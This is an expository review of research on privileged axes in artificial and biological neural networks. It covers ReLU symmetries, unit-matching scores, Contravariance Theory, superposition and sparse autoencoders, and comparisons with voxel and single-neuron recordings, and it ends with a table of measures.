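Longon and colleagues trained copies of small networks from different random starts. The copies stored many of the same features but mixed them differently across units. When the researchers compared these mixtures, almost no unit had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. They then matched the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which separate the features, instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for networks with 8 units, possibly because those pairs had fewer features in common. In networks trained on ImageNet, the same procedure raised the scores of deep layers, so some of the disagreement there may also arise because units mix shared features differently.

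## Why would units in different networks come to agree?

If the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, the task does not favour one set of axes over another during training. Khosla and Williams object that a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which may favour certain axes.

A rectifier (ReLU), for example, never outputs negative numbers, but rotating its outputs usually produces some, so a ReLU layer generally can't produce the rotated outputs. It can only rotate its responses before the rectifier, and the next layer usually can't undo that rotation.

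### A rotation that ReLU does not preserve

The toy populations X and Y differ only by a 45-degree rotation. Suppose their values are responses before a rectifier. Each cell gives the responses of the two units.

| Stimulus | X before | X after | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71, 0 | 0.71, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| B | −0.71, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0.71 | 0, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
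| D | 0, −0.71 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

After the rectifier, B and D produce the same response in X, so no later layer can distinguish them. In Y, all four stimuli remain distinct. A network that has to give B and D different labels can therefore use Y's axes but not X's. The rectifier also changes the geometry, so linear CKA between the two populations falls from 1 to 0.63.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) work out which linear maps pass through a nonlinearity. For ReLU, these are the invertible matrices G for which some matrix H satisfies ReLU(Gz) = H ReLU(z) for every z. We can find them with a few test inputs. Let eⱼ be the input in which unit j is 1 and all others are 0, and let gⱼ be column j of G.

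1. For z = −eⱼ, the right-hand side is 0. So ReLU(−gⱼ) = 0, which means that gⱼ has no negative entries.
2. For z = eⱼ, column j of H equals ReLU(gⱼ), which is gⱼ itself. So H = G.
3. For z = eⱼ − eₖ, the equation becomes ReLU(gⱼ − gₖ) = gⱼ. This fails if gⱼ and gₖ both have a positive entry in the same row, so each row of G has at most one positive entry.

Since G is invertible, it must have exactly one positive entry in each row and column, so the only invertible maps that commute with ReLU are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. A matching score with per-unit scaling ignores exactly these changes, so it is a natural measure for ReLU layers. With a sigmoid, only reorderings commute, and with no nonlinearity, every invertible map does.

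Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the channels of one layer before its rectifier, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Randomly reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy much less than randomly rotating them. They also joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale channels. The original networks averaged 91.3% accuracy, and the joined network lost less than 10% at all but one layer. With an unrestricted affine connecting layer, it lost almost none. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between two training runs.

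Two further experiments changed the nonlinearity. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units of a ResNet-50 responded to a concept people can name, and found fewer after rotating the axes. When they trained a version without the rectifier at the output of each block, rotation no longer lowered the count, though this version had far fewer such units to begin with. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, used activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along the units. In small networks trained to reconstruct images, the responses clustered around the chosen directions, not the units. The optimiser and initial weights had no preferred directions, so this is good evidence that the activation function makes certain axes special.

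Two networks can each have special axes without sharing them. Their units could align with different features, and rotating either network's representation would still disrupt that alignment. Special axes alone therefore don't explain why two networks develop similar tunings.

### Training networks towards and away from a reference

Units may come to agree because some tunings serve the task better. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks for 20 epochs each to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks were 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs, the small convolutional design that Godfrey and colleagues used. An extra term in the loss rewarded either a high or a low soft matching score with one layer of a reference network.

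At every layer, the networks trained to match the reference classified more accurately than those trained to avoid it (p < 0.0001). The gap was wider in deeper layers. Each test had 18 degrees of freedom, so it compared 20 networks. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help performance when a network has nonlinear activation functions.

The difference in accuracy is convincing, but it has other possible causes. Avoiding the reference adds an objective that competes with classification, while matching it adds one that helps, because a trained network's responses contain information about how to classify the images. The score also depends on geometry, not just tuning. A network can lower it by representing the images in a completely different way, and its accuracy may suffer for that reason, regardless of its axes.

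A better control would be a randomly rotated copy of the reference. It has the same information and geometry, so if networks trained to match the original still did better, the axes would be the likely reason. Adding a group trained without the extra term would show whether matching raises accuracy or avoidance lowers it.

### From linear similarity to matched units

Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi offer a mathematical explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that both solve it can differ less. Their main result connects two kinds of similarity between networks P and Q, measured on the responses before the nonlinearity.

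- The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns P's responses into Q's without losing any information.
- They are strongly aligned if, in addition, each unit of P is a nonzero multiple of some unit of Q.

The result applies only to axes that the network uses. A ReLU unit's axis is used if the unit's input is positive for some stimuli and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Other units contribute no nonlinearity. A unit whose input is always negative outputs zero, and one whose input is always positive passes it through unchanged, so the network could absorb that unit into the surrounding linear steps.

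Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes at a given layer with which any network of the chosen architecture can bring its loss down to ε. This serves as the measure of how hard the task is. Theorem 1 states that if P and Q are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used axis of P at the first of them has its own counterpart in Q, provided no two used axes cross zero in the same place. If the layer has d units and P reaches a loss of ε, then

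share of P's axes with a counterpart ≥ m(ε)/d.

If a task needs at least 48 used axes in a layer of 64 units, at least 75% of the units must match.

The proof relies on the kink in ReLU, the point at zero where its slope changes.

1. Between the two layers, P computes W ReLU(z) + b. The slope of this function changes only where some unit crosses zero. Where unit j crosses zero, the change is proportional to column j of W, which isn't zero if the axis is used.
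2. Weak alignment at the second layer means that Q's responses there are an affine function of P's. An affine map that loses no information can't remove a kink, so Q's function has a kink in the same place.
3. Q's function has kinks only where one of its own units crosses zero. Some unit i of Q must therefore cross zero exactly where unit j of P does.
4. Weak alignment at the first layer makes unit i of Q an affine function of P's responses. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so the two units match.

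X and Y illustrate the theorem with a case where the kinks differ. The two populations are perfectly aligned before the rectifier, but X has its kinks along the axes of the plane and Y has them along the diagonals. No affine map relates their responses after the rectifier, because B and D coincide in one population but not in the other.

The same kinks constrain how many different sets of weights can compute one function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that whenever the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input, there is a set of weights of positive measure for which reordering and rescaling units are the only changes to the weights that leave the network's function intact. This result applies to networks that compute exactly the same function, but two training runs only produce functions that roughly agree.

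Strong alignment also differs from a perfect matching score. Theorem 1 allows the multiple to be negative, since z and −z cross zero in the same place, but a matching score treats them as opposites. Strong alignment also counts identical units only once. X and Z are strongly aligned, although their soft matching score is 0.83.

### Working backwards from the output

Theorem 1 assumes weak alignment. A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, derives it from the networks' outputs. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and every earlier layer is minimal (roughly, no unit is redundant), they are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers.

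The proof works backwards one layer at a time. If two networks are weakly aligned at a layer, each gives a way to write the same function as a weighted sum of nonlinear units. For minimal layers, the two sums almost always have to contain the same units. This aligns the previous layer, and the argument repeats.

"Almost always" allows for exceptions such as blocks of layers that together pass their input through unchanged. Such a block could be inserted at different depths in the two networks without changing the output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions among minimal networks have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would never produce them. But training doesn't choose weights at random. They see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

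Real networks are never exactly aligned, so both theorems have approximate versions. For Theorem 1 the bound becomes

m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d),

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the root mean square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and W is now the second network's weights between them. The constant κ depends on how close a match has to be to count. The proof shows that κ is positive by ruling out the alternative: if units stayed mismatched while the errors shrank to zero, the limit would be a pair of networks that contradicts the exact theorem. This doesn't give a value for κ, and Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate one. If κ were 0.01, the squared error would be multiplied by 10,000, and the bound would be useless for any realistic network. What the approximate theorem does guarantee is that the used axes match eventually, as the errors approach zero.

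The approximate zippering bound has a similar weakness. If the error at the last layer is e, the share of matched axes at an earlier layer of d units is at least

1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where θ is the required accuracy of a match (1 for a perfect one) and L is the largest factor by which the error can grow on the way back. Suppose the error can double at each of five layers, so L = 32. With d = 64 and θ = 0.9, the bound is 1 − 1,600e², which says nothing unless e is below 0.025.

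### What the zipper pattern implies

The theory's main experimental support comes from *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, which compared AlexNet-like networks trained on ImageNet from different random initializations. Before each nonlinearity, one network's responses were close to a linear function of another's. After the nonlinearity, the responses were much less similar, but the next layer's weights made them similar again. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop in similarity as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities, and the recovery as a sign that each layer discards what is specific to one network.

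The pattern shows that networks can be nearly weakly aligned at adjacent layers, as the theorem assumes. But the divergence after each nonlinearity is evidence against full strong alignment. If every unit in one network were a positive multiple of its counterpart in the other, ReLU would preserve the relation, and the networks would be as similar after the nonlinearity as before it. Many units must therefore lack a close counterpart or have one with the opposite sign. Both theorems allow this, because the affine maps are only approximate and the next layer may give the unmatched units very little weight.

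### Wide networks have room to differ

The strength of the theory's guarantee depends on the ratio m(ε)/d, which nobody has measured. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high in trained networks. They point out that a ResNet has few channels compared with the variety in ImageNet, and that larger language models keep reaching a lower loss, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. They propose measuring the ratio by pruning units or by retraining networks with narrower layers.

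The evidence from scaling is weak. A wider network may reach a lower loss because it is easier to train, even if a narrower one with the right weights could do as well. Since m(ε) is a minimum over all possible networks, including ones that training would never find, it could be far below the number of axes a trained network uses. This alone wouldn't refute the theory, because Theorem 1 matches every used axis and m(ε)/d is only a lower limit. But if a network's spare units can be used in any way, two networks are less likely to be weakly aligned in the first place.

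Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how much a network's hidden representation can vary when it has spare units. They study networks with one hidden layer and find that the known ways of changing the weights without changing the function only add, duplicate or rescale hidden units. The simplest case is adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, which changes the representation but not the output.

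With enough spare units, a network's geometry can become almost anything. Suppose there are P stimuli, none of which is an affine combination of the others. Then P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are enough to bring the correlation between the network's table of stimulus similarities and any other such table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 images, that is 4,949 units. Theiss and colleagues conclude that a hard task alone doesn't force networks to agree, especially if people build larger networks for harder tasks.

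These results support unit matching more than they support comparing geometry. In a network of any width, each kink that the function needs must appear in at least one unit, possibly with its sign reversed. If two networks with d units each share m units, and all other pairs of units are uncorrelated, the soft matching score is m/d. Partial matching can still find the shared units even if the unshared ones dominate the geometry.

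Training may also limit the freedom. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same geometry, whatever their width. Penalizing large weights pushes training toward such networks. For example, a unit with no outgoing weight adds to the sum through its incoming weights without affecting the output, so the penalty removes it.

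But even minimizing the sum of squared weights doesn't determine the soft matching score. If we replace one ReLU unit with two copies and divide each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √2, the function, the geometry and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but the unit counts twice in the score. So two networks could both have the smallest possible sum and still differ in the proportions of their units, as X and Z do.

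### Does the choice of measure matter for hard tasks?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right way to compare models with brains is "a bit moot", because on a hard task, systems that are similar even in a loose sense must also be similar in a strict sense. They make an exception for RSA and CKA, which they would first correct for duplicated and rescaled units.

The theorems do not fully support the conclusion. Recognising ImageNet photographs is one of their own examples of a demanding task, yet the convolutional networks that Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla trained on it matched better after a rotation than after a reordering. Different measures also rank systems differently in practice. The theorems describe what happens as networks approach exact linear similarity with few redundant units. Current networks are some way from that limit, and a matching score is useful partly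 because it shows how far.

According to *Contravariance Theory*, a transformer's attention heads and the hidden units inside its layers should have privileged axes, but its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, need not. This fits the results for the vision transformers in which rotation made no detectable difference, since the class token is part of the residual stream.

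Language models fit this explanation less well. de Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with other language models, including a copy trained from a different random start, by pairing each unit with its best match in the other model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs of models. A weak preference for particular axes could come from other steps that treat each coordinate separately. One candidate they mention is Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's update separately.

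### When units are the wrong axes

So far the units have been the natural candidates for shared axes. In a network with superposition, which stores more features than it has units, the shared axes may be the features instead. Longon and colleagues show what a matching score then measures. Suppose two networks represent the same F features, and the table Z holds the value of each feature for each stimulus. Each unit is a weighted sum of features, so the response matrices are ZA and ZB, where each column of A or B is the recipe for one unit. If the features are uncorrelated and have length one, the table of inner products between units is

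(ZA)ᵀ(ZB) = AᵀB.

The features have dropped out, so the score depends only on how similar the recipes are.

Superposition also undermines the assumption behind Theorem 1. If each network has N units that mix F features at random, one network's units cover only N of the F dimensions that the other draws on. Linear regression from one network to the other then explains about N/F of the variance, or half for 32 units and 64 features. Such networks aren't even weakly aligned, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, however hard the task is.

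The shared features may still be recoverable. Longon and colleagues show that if each stimulus involves only a few features, and the recipes keep different combinations of features distinguishable, an ideal method for finding sparse solutions recovers the same features from both networks. The matching score between the recovered features is then 1.

Sparse autoencoders only approximate this ideal. They brought the score close to 1 for the small networks with 32 units, which represented nearly all of the 64 known features. They raised the score in deep layers of ImageNet networks but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet-50. In a vision transformer, the score rose in both layers tested, and by more in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that middle layers contain simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits there.

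Linear regression is a useful check because it can mix features in any proportion, so only the predicting network's features need separating. Using the autoencoder's outputs as predictors usually improved predictions of another network's units. It also improved predictions of voxels in high-level visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But when Longon and colleagues replaced the units in both networks with autoencoder outputs, regression scores fell in every case except the small networks with 32 units. They attribute the drop to errors that build up across two imperfect autoencoders.

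These results make it plausible that superposition hides some of the agreement between networks, but nobody knows the true features of a network trained on ImageNet. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering existing ones. Training two autoencoders on the same network and matching their outputs would show how much disagreement comes from the method alone.

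Superposition and *Contravariance Theory* also suggest opposite effects of width. Narrower layers should match better if networks differ mainly because they have spare units, as long as the layers can still solve the task, but worse if superposition is the main reason, because each unit has to combine more features. Training networks of several widths on one task and comparing their matching scores before and after separating the features would help show which effect is larger.

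## What do matching scores show in brain recordings?

Khosla and Williams first applied soft matching to brain recordings because very different networks seemed to resemble the brain equally well. Neuroscientists associate the ventral stream of high-level visual cortex with recognising objects, the lateral stream with perceiving motion and social interactions, and the dorsal stream with guiding actions. A network trained only to classify objects should therefore resemble the ventral stream most. Yet earlier studies had found that such networks predicted the other two streams well too. Vision transformers also did as well as convolutional networks, although only convolutional networks were inspired by the biology of vision.

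One possible explanation was that linear regression is too permissive to reveal the differences, and that a measure sensitive to individual units would do better.

### Four networks and three streams

Khosla and Williams used the 1,000 NSD photographs that four participants had each seen three times. They compared the voxels of each stream with the penultimate layers of four networks, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The networks were the convolutional networks ResNet50 and AlexNet, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and a hybrid, R50+ViT-B/16, in which the transformer receives feature maps from a ResNet50 instead of image patches.

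For linear predictivity, they predicted each voxel from a weighted sum of a layer's units, with a penalty on the squared weights. They fitted the weights on 700 photographs and tested the predictions on 200. They used the remaining 100 to choose the penalty's strength from eight values between 0.0001 and 10,000, separately for each participant and stream. A stream's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over its voxels. The penalty is essential here because ResNet50's penultimate layer has 2,048 units, far more than the 700 photographs.

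Linear predictivity gave similar scores to the pairings of network and stream. With soft matching, however, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than the lateral or dorsal stream. Khosla and Williams plot these scores without listing them, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

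### Two convolutional networks against two transformers

The claim about architecture is based on four networks. If their order were random, both convolutional networks would still rank above both transformers one time in six. Scanning more people would not change this, because there would still be only four networks. The hybrid is also not a clear example of a transformer, because a ResNet50 does its early processing.

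In the standard versions of these networks, the penultimate layers of AlexNet and ResNet50 also come after a rectifier, while those of the transformers have no such nonlinearity. When Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared vision transformers with each other, rotating the class token made no detectable difference to the matching score. The transformers' low scores against the brain may therefore come from the choice of layer, and their hidden units would make a fairer comparison.

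Training may matter as much as architecture. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested whether a small group of a network's units carries most of the information that predicts the brain. They fitted a penalised regression from the units to the voxels of one NSD participant, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and refitted the regression with only the top few per cent. Then they did the same with ten random rotations of the units, and with the principal components. The full regression predicts equally well from all of these, so a difference can appear only when some of the axes are missing. Their specialisation score is

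(original − rotated) / (principal components − rotated),

where each term stands for the prediction scores across a range of percentages.

Some vision transformers had highly specialised units, in a few cases as specialised as the principal components, even though the layers tested have no nonlinearity at their output. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained on captioned images or on unlabelled images had more specialised units than those trained on ImageNet categories. Khosla and Williams used only transformers trained on ImageNet categories, so their result may not extend to transformers in general.

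Robinson and Bonner's result comes from a single participant and may have a simpler explanation. Transformers often have a few units with very large responses. These units account for much of the variance, so they lie close to the principal components, and a penalised regression relies on them heavily. Soft matching with per-unit scaling would give them no extra weight. The experiment is good evidence that the original axes of some transformers aren't interchangeable with random ones, but it doesn't show that individual units are tuned like individual voxels.

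### Tuning, or features the brain lacks?

Soft matching differs from the 2023 regression in direction as well as strictness. The regression only predicted brain responses from network units, so it could ignore units that didn't improve the prediction, whereas soft matching must match every network unit.

Suppose a layer contains an exact copy of every voxel's tuning curve plus an equal number of unrelated units, and all the tuning curves are uncorrelated. Predicting the voxels from the layer by regression gives an R² of 1. Predicting the layer from the voxels gives an R² of 0.5, the same as the soft matching score. In this example, the lower R² in the second regression reflects the extra units, even though regression is not sensitive to tuning.

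This may partly explain the result for the four networks. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* repeated the comparison with penalised regression in both directions, which separated the networks more than soft matching did. So the 2023 result doesn't establish that a measure has to track individual units to distinguish these networks. However, the reverse regression uses noisy voxels as predictors, and the researchers had no way to correct for that noise.

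Randomly rotating each network's layer would test tuning more directly. Rotation leaves both regression scores essentially unchanged. If the convolutional networks lost their lead under soft matching after rotation, the lead would depend on their axes. If they kept it, the lead would come from their geometry or from the transformers' extra features.

### Sparse components in the same three streams

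The preference for the ventral stream has support from another measure that is sensitive to tuning. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, introduced Sparse Component Alignment (SCA), which compares pairs of stimuli as RSA does but replaces distances with a question about shared components:

1. Approximate the response matrix by the product of two smaller tables. One gives the response of 20 components to every image, and the other gives each component's weight in every voxel. Neither table may contain negative numbers.
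2. For every pair of images, record a 1 if the same component responds most strongly to both, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this 50 times, because the fitting procedure is random, and average the resulting tables of ones and zeros.
4. Do the same for the network, and correlate the two averaged tables.

Four images might have responses of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) in two components. SCA groups the first image with the second and the third with the fourth, because the images in each pair have the same strongest component. Yet the second and third images are closest together, at a distance of 0.28, compared with 0.42 within each pair. The boundary between the groups lies halfway between the axes, so rotating the axes moves it.

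Banning negative numbers fixes the axes. Principal components rotate with the data, but non-negative components generally don't. In simulations, Marvi and colleagues rotated artificial data by between 2.25 and 9 degrees in a varying number of planes. SCA fell further as the angle and the number of planes increased, while RSA stayed high. Some of this fall may instead occur because rotation can make responses negative, which the method can't reproduce.

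They then compared seven networks with the three streams in four NSD participants. These are the scores they give for AlexNet:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Linear regression, trained network | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained network | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained network | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

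The dorsal stream scores highest under regression, although the ventral stream leads under the other measures. Lower noise in the ventral voxels is unlikely to be the only reason for that lead, because noise in the dorsal voxels would have lowered the dorsal regression score too.

The ventral advantage appears in the RSA scores of Marvi and colleagues, which contradicts their claim that it is "invisible to standard alignment metrics". The ventral stream leads the other two streams by 0.125 and 0.148 under RSA and by 0.140 and 0.129 under SCA, so the gaps are about the same size. The relative contrast is larger under SCA, where the ventral score is three to four times the others, compared with about 1.6 to 1.7 times under RSA. In the lateral and dorsal streams, the trained network's SCA score also falls almost to the level of an untrained one. Much of the ventral advantage is therefore already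 present in the geometry, where a matching score could pick it up.

The measure in this study closest to permutation Procrustes pairs the 20 components of a network one-to-one with those of a stream and averages the correlations. With this measure, Marvi and colleagues found only modest similarity in all three streams. They conclude that SCA's result depends on how it builds the tables of image pairs as well as on the components. A network and the ventral stream may therefore sort images into similar groups without having closely matched response profiles.

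The highest score a network could reach under SCA may also be lower in some streams. Only two dorsal components recurred reliably across the four participants, compared with five in each other stream. If a stream's components vary from person to person, its table of image pairs will agree poorly with any network's. A comparison with behaviour hints at the same problem. Participants had arranged some of the NSD images by how similar they looked. Under RSA, agreement with these judgements declined gradually from the ventral stream to the lateral and then the dorsal, but the SCA tables did not show the intermediate levels. Comparing participants with each other using SCA would show how high a network could score in each stream.

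### Tunings that recur across people

The components themselves are evidence that some tunings recur across people. Marvi and colleagues named each component after the images that drove it most. They then checked the names against ratings from online participants, who judged, for example, how prominent hands were in a photograph. The table gives the correlation between ratings and responses.

| Stream | Components |
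|---|---|
| Ventral | faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
| Lateral | implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, reachable spaces 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

Marvi and colleagues kept only components consistent across participants, so the table shows that shared tunings exist but not how much of each stream they account for.

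In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) tested for privileged axes in several types of neural data and in convolutional networks trained on natural stimuli. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same modality. The 2025 conference abstract names no datasets and gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that brains share axes but not any estimate of how closely those axes agree.

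They also report that the privileged axes have practical advantages, including that fewer neurons need to be active. In the toy populations from the earlier sections, for example, X has two active responses across the four stimuli after a rectifier, while Y has four. However, after the rectifier, X no longer distinguishes stimulus B from stimulus D.

Another advantage is less wiring. A downstream neuron can read the signal x₁ from one unit of X, but needs both units of Y, since x₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2. The difference grows with population size. If a random rotation mixes 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance, recovering an original signal exactly requires connections to essentially all 1,000 mixtures. With only the ten most useful connections, the best reconstruction has a correlation of about 0.29 with the signal. This is a serious problem for the brain, where a neuron can receive input from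 only a small fraction of the cells in another area.

The third reported advantage is better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The same reasoning makes this plausible. If each connection already carries a useful signal, a readout with few connections has less freedom to fit noise.

All these benefits depend on what information downstream neurons use. Axes aligned with faces and places, for example, save wiring only if later areas use information about faces and places. People could then develop similar axes because their brains use similar information. Biological importance is one obvious reason their brains would use the same information, but it isn't necessary for units to become selective for particular classes. Srivastava and colleagues point out that artificial networks also develop such units, although nothing in their training reflects the importance of faces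 or food to humans.

Two people's brains can share axes without their voxels being copies of each other. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* tests how well each participant's voxels in seven NSD visual areas predict the same area in another participant. Soft matching was less accurate than penalised regression, and restricting regressions to a few predictors also reduced accuracy. As in the convolutional networks, axes can agree better than chance even when a free mixture of units fits much better.

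### What agreement between voxels means

An NSD voxel has a volume of 5.8 cubic millimetres, which in cortex contains roughly hundreds of thousands of neurons. Its tuning curve depends on which neurons happen to lie together as well as on how each one is tuned. This can make two brains look either more similar or less similar than their neurons are.

Averaging magnifies whatever the neurons have in common. Suppose a fraction c of every neuron's variance comes from one shared signal, such as the overall contrast of the image, and the rest is unique to that neuron. Two neurons from different brains then correlate at c. If each voxel averages n such neurons, the unique parts shrink and two voxels from different brains correlate at

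c / (c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the correlation is 0.01 between neurons and 0.99 between voxels, before measurement noise. This signal would look like shared axes in an ordinary rotation test, as it can in networks, unless the test were limited to rotations that keep the population average fixed.

The opposite error occurs when two brains contain the same neurons arranged differently across voxels. If one brain has neurons of types x₁ and x₂ in separate voxels, its two voxels have the tuning curves of X. If the other brain has an even mix of both types in each voxel, both of its voxels respond as (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The matching score is 0.71, although the neurons are identical. Sparse components can partly undo this mixing when the proportions vary from voxel to voxel, but not when every voxel contains the same mixture.

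Spatial arrangement also complicates the choice of baseline. A voxel sums the activity of its neurons, but a random rotation combines voxels using weights, about half of which are negative. A scanner therefore couldn't have measured the rotated population from the same tissue by using a different grid. A stricter baseline would combine the measurements into new voxels using only positive weights. If the original voxels still matched better across people, the likely reason would be that similarly tuned neurons cluster together in both brains.

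Neuroscientists have long known of such clusters, including patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces or places. Kapoor and colleagues also found that voxels from early visual areas tend to match voxels in the corresponding area of another person. Agreement between voxels is good evidence for shared tuning at the scale of these clusters, but it provides little evidence about single cells, where the debate about tuning began.

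Measurement noise also limits the individual matches. A voxel with a noise ceiling of 36% after three showings of each photograph would have a ceiling of only 16% after one showing, and would need about ten showings to reach 65%. Collecting more repeats would make each tuning curve more reliable, but matching also needs distinct photographs, and participants would see fewer of them in the same scanning time.

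### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes avoid the pooling, and single-cell recordings show at least one striking resemblance between networks and brains. *Contravariance Theory* describes how many V1 neurons have tuning similar to that of edge detectors in the early layers of trained networks. This resemblance was clear long before matching scores existed, but it involves a kind of tuning that people can recognise by eye.

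*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* also tests soft matching on single neurons. The data come from Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that record many cells at once, in six brain areas of 31 mice. The mice saw 118 stimuli, and the researchers averaged the responses over 50 trials. For each area, they predicted the responses of a held-out mouse's cells from the pooled cells of the other mice. To turn a transport plan into a prediction for a cell, they averaged the responses of its partners, weighting each partner by the plan and by its correlation with the cell.

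Of the methods compared, soft matching predicted the held-out mouse least accurately, and linear regression did substantially better. The methods ranked in the same order between human participants and between networks. The mouse result may not mean that mouse neurons lack close counterparts, however, because the test puts matching at a disadvantage.

Pooling is part of the difficulty. If the pool has 30 times as many cells as the held-out mouse, the transport plan must spread each of that mouse's cells over at least 30 partners, so even a perfect counterpart receives at most a thirtieth of a cell's weight. Semi-matching, or partial soft matching with a small s, could use only the best partners.

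The small number of stimuli makes it harder to find the right partners. With 118 stimuli, the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates would correlate with a given cell at about 0.30 by chance, which is high enough to displace a true but noisy partner. Testing the matching on held-out stimuli can't recover a partner that was missed.

The right partner may not be in the recording either, because a probe samples only a small fraction of an area's cells. This problem gets worse as tuning varies in more ways. If cells differ only in preferred orientation, 100 recorded cells cover the range well and nearly every cell has a close neighbour. If tuning varies along d independent dimensions, the typical gap between neighbouring cells shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cells. For 100 cells, the gap is about a tenth of the range in two dimensions but nearly half of it in six. With 1,000 cells,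 the gap in six dimensions would still be about a third of the range.

Missing cells usually hurt matching more than regression. If the counterpart of x₁ is missing but the recording contains y₁ and y₂, regression can combine them to recover x₁ exactly, while matching can't do better than 0.71. The gap between regression and soft matching in mice therefore reflects both real differences in tuning and sparse sampling. Recomputing both scores with progressively more cells and stimuli would help separate these effects, as would comparing the results with those from randomly rotated populations.

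Another mouse result is indirectly relevant to tuning. The researchers tried a version of regression that approximately reverses each neuron's nonlinearity, applies a linear map, and then applies a nonlinearity again. It predicted the held-out mouse better than plain linear regression did, which suggests that two mice are closer to being linearly related in their neurons' inputs than in their firing rates. This fits the idea that a nonlinearity acting on each cell separately makes some axes special, but it doesn't show that two mice share those axes. In the human data, the method did no better than plain regression, perhaps because voxels blur the effect.

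Strict one-to-one matching can't hold for whole mammalian brains, since the number of neurons in the human neocortex alone can differ by up to a factor of two between people. It makes more sense in small nervous systems. *Inferring and Learning from Neuronal Correspondences* (2015) describes a different matching method, which paired individual neurons across six leeches. The matched neurons had similar functions and physical properties, and a model trained on the other five animals could predict a neuron's activity. Pooling the matched recordings also allowed earlier predictions of whether a leech would swim or crawl after a stimulus. Many leech neurons have a recognisable size and position, so researchers can check a match without relying on the neurons' responses. Most neurons in the mammalian cortex can't be identified this way, so a match between two mice is much harder to verify.

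## Do stricter measures tell systems apart better?

Researchers can rarely confirm that two matched neurons in the mammalian cortex really correspond, but they can test a measure on whole systems whose relations they know. For example, two ResNets should score as more alike than a ResNet and a vision transformer, and one person's V1 should score as more similar to a second person's V1 than to the second person's V4.

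The usual statistic for such tests is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between)/2).

The μ's are the average similarity scores for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, and the σ²'s are the variances of those scores. If pairs within a group average 0.6, pairs from different groups average 0.4, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.05, d′ is 4. If both standard deviations double to 0.1, d′ falls to 2.

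### Sorting vision models into families

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 35 networks trained on ImageNet. They grouped the networks into six families by architecture and by whether training used category labels. The largest family has 14 convolutional networks trained with labels, and the others have four or five members each. Two of the families, ConvNeXt and Swin, combine features of convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers compared the networks' penultimate layers on 50,000 photographs.

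| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
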